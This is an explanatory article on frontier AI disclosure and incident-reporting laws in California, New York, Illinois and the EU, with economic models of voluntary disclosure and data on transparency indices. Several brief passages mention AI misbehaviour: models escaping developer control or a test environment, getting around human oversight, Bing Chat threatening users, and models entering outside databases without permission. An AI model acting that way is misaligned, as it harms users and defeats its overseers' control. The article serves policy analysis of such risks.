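# Disclosure duties and incident reporting for frontier AI: how they work, what they reveal and what they cost

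## What disclosure and incident-reporting duties are

A disclosure duty is a legal duty to give information to the public or a government, but not to obtain permission. Between 2024 and 2026, the European Union, California, New York and Illinois each enacted such duties for the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. An incident-reporting duty is a disclosure duty that requires a company to notify an authority by a deadline when something goes wrong in a way the law defines.

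New York and Illinois copied most of their definitions from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025), so California's definitions serve for all three states.

### Models, developers and catastrophic risk

These statutes define a foundation model as an AI model that is trained on a broad set of data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. The models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT are foundation models. A frontier model is a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic). As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each text fragment in the training data. A model with one trillion parameters therefore exceeds the threshold after about 17 trillion fragments.

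The total includes later rounds of training as well as the original run, so the law firm Cooley, in *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), advised companies that retrain or heavily modify frontier models to check whether the law covers them. Another law firm, Crowell & Moring, wrote in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* that a handful of models exceed the threshold so far, and cited projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

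A frontier developer is a person or firm that has trained or begun to train a frontier model. If the developer and its affiliates had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a large frontier developer and has additional duties.

Most of those duties concern catastrophic risk, which the American laws define narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than one billion dollars in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped the control of its developer or user, or acted without meaningful human supervision in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had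 done it. A chatbot's bad medical advice to one patient falls outside the definition, however serious the result, and a fall in share prices does not count as property damage.

European law uses different terms, such as "provider" for a developer, and has a wider reach. The European Commission, in *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, treats a model as "general-purpose" if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, carries "systemic risk", though the Commission is reviewing that threshold. The definition of systemic risk in the text of *Article 55* on artificialintelligenceact.eu includes foreseeable harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole that can spread at scale, and it sets no minimum number of deaths.

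### Three channels of information

Developers must make some disclosures public. A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. Every frontier developer must publish a model report with each new model, and large ones must add summaries of their risk assessments. Companies were already publishing such reports as "system cards" or "model cards", and a card with the required content satisfies the law. Europe requires less to be published. Under *Article 53*, in the European Commission's consolidated text of the Act, the only document a provider must publish is a summary of the content used for training. The provider must also give fuller technical documentation to the authorities on request, and a separate set to firms that build products on the model.

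Confidential reports contain information that legislators thought too sensitive to publish. In the American states, a large frontier developer must send a state office summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its own models. These are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, and are exempt from public-records requests. An earlier version of California's SB 53 included the assessments in its public disclosure requirements, but a late change removed them, according to a California State Assembly analysis. A European provider must notify the Commission within two weeks once a model meets the systemic-risk condition, according to *Art. 52 AI Act*, as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman.

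Incident reports are also confidential, but developers file them after an event rather than on a schedule. The American laws call the event a critical safety incident and list four kinds, three of which require that harm has already occurred. All frontier developers must report these incidents, with deadlines that range from 24 hours to 15 days. Members of the public may also report them. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the state's reports, must give the legislature and the governor an anonymised summary each year. The European counterpart is the serious incident, which providers of systemic-risk models must report "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI.

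### Who decides whether a model may go on the market

Governments can also control a dangerous product through licensing, where an official decides before release whether to allow it. A drug company in the United States cannot sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration has approved it. A licensing law for AI would give some agency the same veto over a model, but none of the four laws does this.

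Under fixed technical standards, legislators or engineers decide even earlier, and for all products at once, what a product must have or do. A maker whose product meets the specification needs no further approval. American car makers certify their own vehicles this way. California came close to setting a standard like this for AI with SB 1047, the bill that preceded SB 53. It would have required developers, before training a model, to have a way to shut it down completely.

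Under liability, the developer makes the decision, and a court settles any dispute after someone has been harmed. The prospect of paying damages is supposed to make the developer careful beforehand.

Under a disclosure duty, the developer also decides whether to release a model, but the duty applies whether or not anyone has been hurt. The American laws also require a large frontier developer to follow the safety framework it has published, and the state attorney general can sue if it does not. If the framework rules out releasing models above some level of risk, releasing one breaks the law. The developer may change the framework but must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

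New York and Illinois require large frontier developers to register rather than obtain a licence. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the text of the state's amended law, bars them from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have a current disclosure statement on file and have paid their share of the regulator's costs. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same rule. Both statutes require the statement to list the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact persons, and neither sets a test of the model's safety that an official could use to refuse the statement.

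In the European Union, a provider needs no approval to release a model, but besides disclosing information it must evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks and keep the model secure against intruders. Since August 2026 the European Commission has also been able to demand measures against a risk, or to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The AI Office says it prefers to talk with companies about compliance first, and to use the formal powers only when talks are not enough.

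### From a federal order to state laws

The first American reporting duty for frontier models came from a federal executive order that President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023. It required companies to tell the Department of Commerce about training runs above 10^26 operations, how they protected the resulting models and how the models performed in safety tests. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, but the state laws later used the same threshold.

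By mid-September 2026 Congress had not passed a law to replace the order. In *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, Reuters reporters Merken and Scarcella (2026) found no broad federal requirement to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. Older laws cover some cases. For example, a publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of judging it material to investors, and all 50 states require notice when certain personal data leak.

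Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's first attempt, SB 1047, in September 2024. Besides the shutdown requirement, the bill contained annual independent audits, a 72-hour deadline for incident reports and penalties of up to 10 per cent of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones. Newsom asked for an approach based more firmly on evidence, and in June 2025 a group of academics and policy experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, produced the California Report on Frontier AI Policy. The report favoured transparency, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting adverse events. State senator Scott Wiener, who also introduced SB 1047, followed that advice in SB 53. The new bill left out the shutdown and pre-training rules, the audits, the 72-hour deadline and the cost-based penalties, according to the Future of Privacy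 Forum's *California's SB 53*. Legislators narrowed it again before the final vote, cutting the maximum penalty from ten million dollars to one million and limiting some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm. Anthropic supported the bill. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

New York narrowed its law in the same way after the bill had passed. The legislature approved the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The original text banned the release of any model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". A developer would have made that judgement first, and the attorney general could have contested it. The amendment that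 Hochul signed on 27 March 2026 removed the ban. It also removed the annual audit and a section protecting whistleblowers, and cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Cooley. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for incident reports. It also gave a new office in its Department of Financial Services the power to add reporting requirements by regulation, which California's emergency office does not have.

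Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, largely follows the other two laws but restores the audit requirement. Latham & Watkins's *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first American law to require third-party audits of large AI developers. The auditor reports on whether the company has complied with the law but cannot hold back a model. The Daily Herald reported that Pritzker, at the signing, blamed Congress and the president for failing to pass similar legislation. The White House has urged Congress to displace state AI laws. Until Congress does so, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the three states have in practice set a national standard, because the large developers offer their models everywhere.

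The duties for general-purpose models in the European Union's 2024 AI Act have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce them through investigations and fines only since 2 August 2026, and models on the market before August 2025 have until 2027 to comply, as Agence Europe noted in *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU*.

Binding rules of this kind remain rare elsewhere. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers twenty jurisdictions, including the European Union, that host no frontier developer. Only 22 per cent of the relevant provisions were in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models.

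The European and American state laws differ most in the size of the possible fines. *Article 101*, in the European Commission's text of the Act, sets a ceiling that rises with the company's worldwide turnover, so a provider with ten billion euros in annual sales could owe up to 300 million euros. In California the same company would face at most one million dollars per violation. Smaller frontier developers in the three states must file incident reports and publish model reports, but the main penalty clauses name only large frontier developers.

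| Law and official text | Who is covered | Channels | Start date | Enforcer | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California Legislature | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; fuller duties above $500 million revenue | Publication; confidential summaries; incident reports | 1 January 2026 | Attorney General | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act as amended, New York State Senate | Same thresholds; models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Same three, plus a registration statement | 1 January 2027 | Attorney General; Department of Financial Services for registration | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation; $1,000 a day for failure to register |
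| SB 315, Illinois General Assembly | Same thresholds | Same three, plus a registration statement and a published audit report | 1 January 2027; framework and audit 1 January 2028 | Attorney General; state emergency management agency for registration | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation; $1,000 a day for failure to register |
| AI Act, European Commission | Providers of general-purpose models; fuller duties for systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Public training summary; notification and documents to authorities; incident reports for systemic-risk models | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 | European Commission, through its AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

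## Why governments ask for information and why developers may withhold it

All four laws let developers decide whether to release a model but require them to disclose information, mainly because developers know far more about their models than any government does. An outsider can question a released chatbot, but only the developer's staff see the failed internal tests and the versions that never leave the company.

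*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom requested when he vetoed SB 1047, described two industries that withheld what they knew about the harms of their products. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, yet from 1954 they paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. ExxonMobil's researchers forecast global warming with 63 to 83 per cent accuracy while the company publicly called such projections speculative. Bommasani and colleagues did not accuse AI companies of the same motives, and noted that many had published safety plans voluntarily. But a government that relies on voluntary disclosure cannot easily tell which companies are withholding information.

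### The evidence dilemma

Legislators also have to decide when to act. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report published in November 2026, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which AI changes so fast that an early rule may entrench a policy that does not work, while a late one may leave people exposed to serious harm. They present SB 53 as a way to ease this dilemma by producing evidence for later rules.

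An example shows how much such evidence can be worth. Suppose legislators think there is a 50% chance that a danger is real, and that if it is, a safety rule costing $40 million would prevent $100 million of harm. Doing nothing would cost $50 million on average, while imposing the rule would cost $40 million whether or not the danger is real. If a report could settle the question beforehand, legislators would impose the rule only when it was needed, and the average cost would fall from $40 million to $20 million. They should therefore be willing to spend up to $20 million on the report.

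Most of that value disappears if the report comes late. Suppose that a real danger has an even chance of causing the harm before legislators can respond. Waiting for the report then costs $35 million on average, only $5 million less than imposing the rule at once. If the harm were much larger, waiting would be the worse choice. So the argument for gathering information first is weakest for sudden, very large harms, which these laws were written to prevent.

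Past experience can also mislead. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. The good record was one reason engineers neglected safety warnings. A regulator that receives no incident reports for two years learns something about common failures but little about rare ones. This is why the laws require risk assessments as well as reports of past events.

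California adopted an approach known as "trust but verify". The government trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies or independent experts check the companies' claims. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that governments need this information when they buy AI services, write rules, and decide where to send a limited number of enforcement staff. They also wrote that transparency is not enough by itself, because a company can distort what the public believes even when good evidence is available.

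### Why silence should give a bad developer away

Customers and investors might be expected to demand such useful information themselves, which would make a legal duty to disclose it unnecessary. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) concludes that, under certain conditions, a law requiring disclosure adds nothing to a law against lying.

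He imagined a seller with a closed box holding anywhere from zero to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may keep quiet but not lie. If the seller says nothing, a sensible buyer concludes that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three" and charged more. A seller who says "at least six" must have exactly six, since one with seven would have said seven. Every seller therefore does best by telling the whole truth.

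Economists call this result unravelling. Suppose the quality of each developer's safety work is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and customers reward a developer according to the quality they believe it has. If all developers stay silent, customers assume the average, 0.5, so every developer above 0.5 gains by revealing its true quality. The average among those still silent then falls to 0.25, so every developer above 0.25 reveals its quality too. The average falls again to 0.125, and this continues until only the worst developer has nothing to gain by disclosing.

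In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reached the same result with what he called a persuasion game, in which an interested party chooses what to show a decision-maker. One of his examples was a firm facing its regulator. The decision-maker responds with "extreme skepticism", assuming that anything withheld is very unfavourable, so the interested party's best reply is to disclose everything.

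The argument that firms will disclose voluntarily holds only if disclosure costs nothing, others can check the information, and the audience knows that the firm has it. Grossman contrasted a diamond's weight, which anyone can verify, with a doctor's unverifiable claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. A developer's claim that its model is safe is closer to the doctor's. Grossman suggested that sellers who cannot prove quality offer a full warranty instead, but a developer's promise to pay for a catastrophe is worth little if the damage would exceed the developer's assets.

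Pressure to disclose also depends on the audience caring about what is withheld. Grossman's buyer eats the apples, and so has a reason to care about their quality. A company that buys a coding assistant is not harmed if someone else uses the same model to attack a hospital, so it has less reason to punish a developer for silence.

Frontier AI developers were still far from full disclosure in 2024. Bommasani and colleagues cite that year's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 major developers on how much they disclosed. The average score was 31 per cent for measures to reduce risk and 15 per cent for the effects of models once in use. Some of the missing items may have interested nobody, but scores would have been much higher if people had always taken a developer's silence as a sign that it had something to hide.

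### How costs and doubt keep developers quiet

In 1983 the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia added a cost of disclosure to the theory. This cost includes staff time and the proprietary cost, which is what a firm loses when rivals learn from the information. The main result of his model, as given in Zhu's lecture slides *Discretionary Disclosure* (2015), is that a manager releases information above some threshold of quality and withholds information below it.

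The threshold is easy to work out in the example above. Let disclosure cost an amount c, measured on the same scale as quality, and let t be the quality at which a developer is indifferent between speaking and silence. If it speaks, it receives t − c. If it stays silent, customers assume that its quality lies somewhere between 0 and t and reward it with the average, t/2. Setting the two equal gives:

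t − c = t/2, so t = 2c.

If disclosure costs 0.2, every developer with a quality below 0.4 stays silent. A developer with a quality of 0.9 keeps 0.7 after paying the cost, which is more than the 0.2 at which customers value the silent group. A developer with a quality of 0.3 would keep only 0.1, so it stays silent. At a cost of 0.5 or more, no developer discloses. Customers judge the silent group correctly on average, but they cannot tell a developer at 0.35 from one at 0.05, which is the distinction a regulator would most want to make.

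A law that forced every developer to disclose would fix that, but it would not necessarily be worth having. The 40 per cent who now stay silent would each have to pay 0.2, an average of 0.08 across all developers, and customers already pay that group the right price on average. Within this model, the duty would otherwise only move rewards from worse developers to better ones. Any overall benefit has to come from effects the model leaves out, such as a regulator writing a better rule or a weak developer improving because others can now see its work.

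*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) examines why managers withhold information even when rivals could not use it. The explanation associated with the paper is that outsiders may not know whether a manager has anything to disclose. In a simple example from *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, a seller's quality test sometimes gives no clear result. The seller announces a good result but says nothing after a bad one, so the buyer cannot rule out that the test was inconclusive.

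This doubt has a large effect even when disclosure is free. Suppose customers think it 50 per cent likely that a developer has tested its model well enough to know the model's quality. If they hear nothing, they may be dealing with an untested model, whose expected quality is average, or with a tested one that did badly. The same kind of calculation gives a threshold of about 0.41, and a developer whose model tests below that level stays silent. If customers think it 90 per cent likely that the developer has run the test, the threshold falls to 0.24. If they are certain, it falls to zero and unravelling returns.

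A law should therefore require developers to run the test as well as publish the result. When every large developer must assess catastrophic risk and publish a summary with each new model, readers no longer have reason to assume that a missing summary means nobody ran the test.

Without such a duty, a company may prefer not to learn about dangers, or at least not to record them. Casper and colleagues quote legal guidance warning that an engineer's email about a design flaw may later help an opposing lawyer persuade a jury. They conclude that developers have a "perverse incentive" to suppress documentation of dangers unless the law requires such documentation.

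The two obstacles can also occur together. Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith (2023), in *Disclosing to Informed Traders*, modelled both in a stock market where some investors have private information, and again found that managers disclose only sufficiently good news. They also found that public information from elsewhere can lead managers to disclose more, which is some evidence against the concern that mandatory reports will replace voluntary ones. However, all of these models describe managers trying to raise a price, while a developer deciding whether to publish a dangerous test result must also consider lawsuits, regulators and people who might misuse it.

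### Lessons that mostly help rivals

A report on a failure can help a developer's competitors more than it helps the developer. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, an assistant that sometimes became hostile and threatened users. Microsoft fixed the problems but, according to Casper and colleagues, never published a report on the technical and organisational choices that led to them. Such a report would have helped other researchers while embarrassing only Microsoft.

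Suppose one of six developers discovers that a model has escaped from its test environment. Publishing an account of the failure would cost the developer $3 million in staff time and lost advantage, and would earn it $1 million in goodwill. The other five would each save $2 million by avoiding the same mistake. Publication would produce $11 million in total benefits at a cost of $3 million, but the developer itself would lose $2 million, so it doesn't publish.

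Suppose each of the six has one such failure a year and the law makes them all publish a report. Each loses $2 million on its own report and gains $10 million from the other five, ending the year $8 million better off. A voluntary agreement would be fragile, because any member could save $2 million by not publishing and still read the others' reports. This gives careful developers a reason to support a law that binds their competitors. Senator Scott Wiener's press release *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* (2025) made a related argument for SB 53, that it would turn the companies' voluntary commitments into law and "establish a level playing field".

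The calculation holds only if the other five learn the lesson. A confidential report to a state office saves them nothing until the office shares what it has learned, so the spillover argument supports publication, or at least prompt warnings to the industry, more strongly than it supports confidential filing.

### When disclosure replaces stronger rules

The best-known critics of disclosure laws are the American law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2010), they reviewed studies of loan terms, medical consent forms, privacy notices and many other disclosures, and concluded that disclosure duties regularly fail to improve people's decisions. Between 78 and 96 per cent of suspects in the United States waive their rights after police read them the Miranda warning about silence and legal counsel. In one survey, fewer than one per cent of internet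 users noticed privacy policies. *More Than You Wanted to Know* (Ben-Shahar, 2014) went further, arguing that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good".

*The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2015) argues that lawmakers keep choosing mandated disclosure because it looks cheap, easy and effective. The Truth in Lending Act of 1968, which made lenders state their interest rates and fees, passed the US Senate by 92 to 0. Once a disclosure law passes, lawmakers may consider the job done and avoid the harder work of designing something better. The book urges policymakers to decide which problems need a meaningful response and then look for one that would help.

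Tobacco is a good example of what they fear. The first American regulation of cigarettes, in 1966, was a disclosure duty that required a one-line warning on the packet that smoking might be hazardous. As Bommasani and colleagues recount, the companies lobbied for that line in place of stronger warnings, such as the skull and crossbones proposed in South Dakota, and weak federal rules then displaced stricter state ones.

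But much of the evidence concerns ordinary people facing an unfamiliar decision and a long form. Ben-Shahar and Schneider themselves trace the failures to the hope of solving too many problems "merely by informing unsophisticated decision makers", and accept that people who make a decision regularly become expert at it. They also describe simple disclosures that seem to have worked, such as the hygiene grades in Los Angeles restaurant windows, which influenced customers and led restaurants to become cleaner. *Defending Disclosure*, a response to their book in The Regulatory Review, argues that they overreach by ignoring many such cases. The main readers of a frontier developer's risk assessment are regulators, researchers, journalists and rival engineers, who read such documents as part of their work.

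That reply leaves out how disclosure can change what the disclosing organisation does. In one study that Ben-Shahar and Schneider cite, published report cards made hospitals and doctors reluctant to treat severely ill patients, who would have lowered their scores. Another found that providers moved effort from care that was not reported to care that was. Expert readers would not have prevented either change. A developer could likewise test hard for the dangers named in its published framework and neglect the rest.

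Disclosure may have crowded out stronger AI laws, but this is harder to judge. Although California and New York dropped their tougher provisions, the realistic alternative to SB 53 after Newsom's veto of SB 1047 may have been no law. The audits in the later Illinois law suggest that legislators there did not consider disclosure sufficient. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, who broadly support SB 53, write that American regulation of advanced AI should not end with it.

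Bommasani and colleagues' study cites pesticide rules, building codes and seat belt requirements as examples of regulation that protected people without stifling an industry. All three rest on approvals or fixed requirements, so they also show the limits of information. Carmakers had to install seat belts, and a label describing the danger of driving without one would not have had the same effect.

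### When the call for evidence becomes a reason to wait

Collecting information can give a government a respectable excuse for taking no other action. Casper and colleagues describe a "Deny and Delay Playbook" that industries used in debates over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. In each debate, companies cast doubt on the risks and insisted that there was not yet enough evidence to act. To show how familiar this language has become, Casper and colleagues asked readers to guess the sources of three quotations. They came from 1965 testimony to Congress on tobacco, a 1990 paper against climate action, and a 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed SB 1047.

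The resemblance does not prove that the 2024 letter was wrong. People sometimes ask for more evidence because there is too little, and Casper and colleagues caution against treating everyone who asks for it as a single group. They had a more specific complaint about *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, a 2024 article calling for a high standard of evidence before governments commit to major policies. The article did not disclose that five of its seventeen authors had ties to companies that regulation might affect.

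Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of rule. Substantive regulation limits what a developer may do with its systems, while process regulation governs how it does its work. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a requirement to print nutrition facts is process. They argue that weak evidence can justify postponing a ban, which may prove needless or badly aimed, but cannot justify postponing a duty to produce evidence. They list 15 measures that governments could adopt immediately, including registration of models, risk assessments, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. In their view, the worst likely result is some unnecessary paperwork, though that depends on how much the duties cost and whom they cover.

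The two sides of this argument have moved closer together. Rishi Bommasani and Li Fei-Fei, who both co-wrote the 2024 article, later helped lead the California study. The study treats forecasts, simulations and historical comparisons as evidence alongside observed harm, and points out that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do great damage.

Adopting the 15 measures would not guarantee that anyone acts on the results. None of the American laws specifies a finding that would require legislators to pass a stricter rule, so a government could collect reports indefinitely without acting on them. It is also becoming harder for governments to claim they don't know about the risks. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues observe that risks that were hypothetical when SB 53 passed are now documented, including models exploiting unknown software flaws and entering outside databases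 without permission.

Some developers worry that the reports will be used to justify tighter regulation later. Casper and colleagues accept that this may happen, but argue that it would be because the information had persuaded policymakers. They add that a democratic society should not be protected from knowledge about the products it uses.

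## What developers must publish and whether publication changes conduct

A disclosure duty does little good unless the published documents contain useful information and lead people to act differently. In California, these documents are a safety framework, which covers all of a large developer's frontier models and stays in force from year to year, and a model report for each new release.

### The safety framework

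In SB 53 the California Legislature listed ten subjects. A framework must describe how the developer:

- incorporates national and international standards and the industry's best practices
- sets thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and tests whether a model has reached them
- applies safeguards on the basis of those tests
- reviews the tests and safeguards when it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company
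- uses third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards
- updates the framework, and decides when a modified model needs a new report
- protects the weights of unreleased models (the numbers that make up a trained model) from tampering and theft
- identifies and responds to critical safety incidents
- organises its internal governance so that staff carry out these processes
- manages catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

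The law requires developers to address every subject but sets no standard for their answers, which an analysis for the California State Assembly called a "light-touch approach". One developer might define a threshold as a score on a particular biology test, while another might define it as the point at which a model gives an attacker "significant" help. Both would have addressed the subject, but outsiders could check only the first definition. Anthropic praised the law in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) for leaving developers flexibility in how they carry out their safety measures. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list how detailed frameworks should be among the choices California still has to make as it implements the law.

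A developer must review its framework at least once a year. The 30-day deadline for publishing a change and its justification applies only to a "material modification", a term the law does not define. The law does not require a developer to publish a change before it takes effect. Read literally, it would let a developer relax a rule, release a model under the relaxed rule the next day and tell the public three weeks later.

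### The model report

A developer must publish the model report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. Every frontier developer must provide basic product information in the report: its website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on use.

A large frontier developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to follow its framework. It does not have to publish the test questions or the full scores, and if it used no outside evaluators, it only has to say so.

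The law defines a release as making the model available to a third party, unless the access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. A developer therefore doesn't have to publish a report on a model that only its own staff use, even if that model is more capable than any on the market. The state learns about the risks of such models from confidential summaries.

### What a developer may leave out

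A developer may redact either document where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. For example, it could remove a pathogen's name from a test description and state that it withheld biological detail for public safety.

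No official approves redactions beforehand. Under the five-year rule, the attorney general could later seek the full text in a lawsuit, but readers at publication have to trust the developer's explanation. Trade secrets are the hardest of these grounds for outsiders to judge, because a test method that rivals would like to copy may also be what readers need to judge whether the test was any good.

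### How a voluntary promise becomes enforceable

Twelve companies published safety frameworks after the 2024 AI Seoul Summit (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). These promises were voluntary, but SB 53 made such promises binding for large developers and forbids them to make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance. The law also forbids all frontier developers, large or small, to make such statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time.

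Suppose a developer's framework promises a two-week test for biological weapons risk before every release. If the developer skips the test, it breaks its framework. If its model report then says the test took place, it also makes a false statement. The good-faith exemption may excuse that statement if managers reasonably relied on a mistaken record, but it does not excuse skipping the test. If the developer instead deletes the promise from its framework and publishes the change and its reasons on time, it breaks neither rule.

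This gives companies a reason to promise less and to keep their commitments vague, since precise commitments are easier to break and a breach can bring penalties. Only the attorney general can sue, so a customer or campaign group that spots a breach can do no more than complain. Stelling and colleagues also noted that it is legally unclear what would count as violating a framework.

### Where New York, Illinois and Europe differ

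New York will require the same two documents from January 2027, with the same grounds for redaction and the same ban on false statements, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The state's Department of Financial Services might use its rulemaking power to ask for more specific frameworks without new legislation.

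Illinois adds a check on redactions. From 2028, a large developer's annual auditor may see the unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law, Latham & Watkins reported. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and a summary of the findings. Illinois also requires large developers to publish their model reports in a machine-readable format, which would help researchers compare companies.

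The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice asks companies to document more but publish less. Companies can use this voluntary code to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the *Safety & Security Chapter*, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, a signatory's framework must normally define measurable tiers of risk for each danger, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It must also estimate when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. At least once a year, the signatory must assess whether it has followed the framework and record any lapses.

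Signatories must give the AI Office their unredacted framework within five business days of approving it, and do the same with every update. Each update needs a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed. Signatories have to publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may also remove sensitive commercial information. European officials can therefore hold a company to a measurable threshold that researchers have never seen. In California, researchers can read the whole framework, but it may not contain a measurable threshold.

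### How much developers disclose

Academics at Stanford University and other institutions compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, the longest-running measure of openness in the industry. They write a list of indicators, each a specific piece of information, such as how much computing power a developer used in training. They give each company a point for every indicator on which it has disclosed enough, then show the company its provisional score and consider its objections. Scores range from 0 to 100.

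| Edition | Companies scored | Indicators | Source of information | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | Original list | Public documents found by the researchers | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | Original list | Reports submitted by the companies | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | Revised list | Reports from seven companies; researchers gathered the rest | 41 | 95 |

Much of the rise in 2024 came from the change in method. When the researchers asked companies to write reports, the companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. This is some evidence that asking companies a standard set of questions can get them to disclose facts they would not otherwise publish.

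The fall in scores in 2025 is harder to interpret because the criteria changed, as Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* acknowledges. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) added questions about how companies acquire data and monitor their models, and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Most of the companies scored in both years also did worse, with OpenAI down 14 points and Meta down 29, but they faced different questions. The clearest evidence that companies are disclosing less is information they used to publish and no longer do. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training computation and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

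IBM scored 95 in 2025, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. If so, public scoring can lead the worst performers to improve but has little effect on the rest.

Companies that had signed the European code scored slightly higher than those that had not. This does not show that the code made them more open, since companies that were already more open may have been more willing to sign.

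The index measures how much a company discloses rather than how safely it behaves, so a developer could earn a point by accurately describing a weak safeguard. The 2025 scores also predate SB 53, which took effect the following month, so they can serve only as a baseline for judging the law.

### Vague promises and standard phrases

Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, measures, reduces and governs risk. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent and Cohere lowest at 8 per cent, with a median of 18 per cent.

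Many promises depended on phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", even for decisions as serious as pausing development. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because it used words like "severe" without saying how to measure severity. A reader of such a framework can't predict what the company will do, or check afterwards whether it kept its word.

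Stelling and colleagues assessed what the documents promised rather than what staff did, so a low score does not prove that a company is careless. Vague wording may also reflect uncertainty about how to measure new dangers, whereas nuclear engineers have had decades to develop their methods. But a company that copied the best existing practice on each criterion would have scored 54 per cent, three times the median. Companies could therefore have avoided much of the vagueness by adopting methods that their competitors already used.

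Legal deadlines seem to have made the documents longer without fixing this problem. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that five leading developers had published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. It also said the frameworks had "weak teeth" because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes the final decision.

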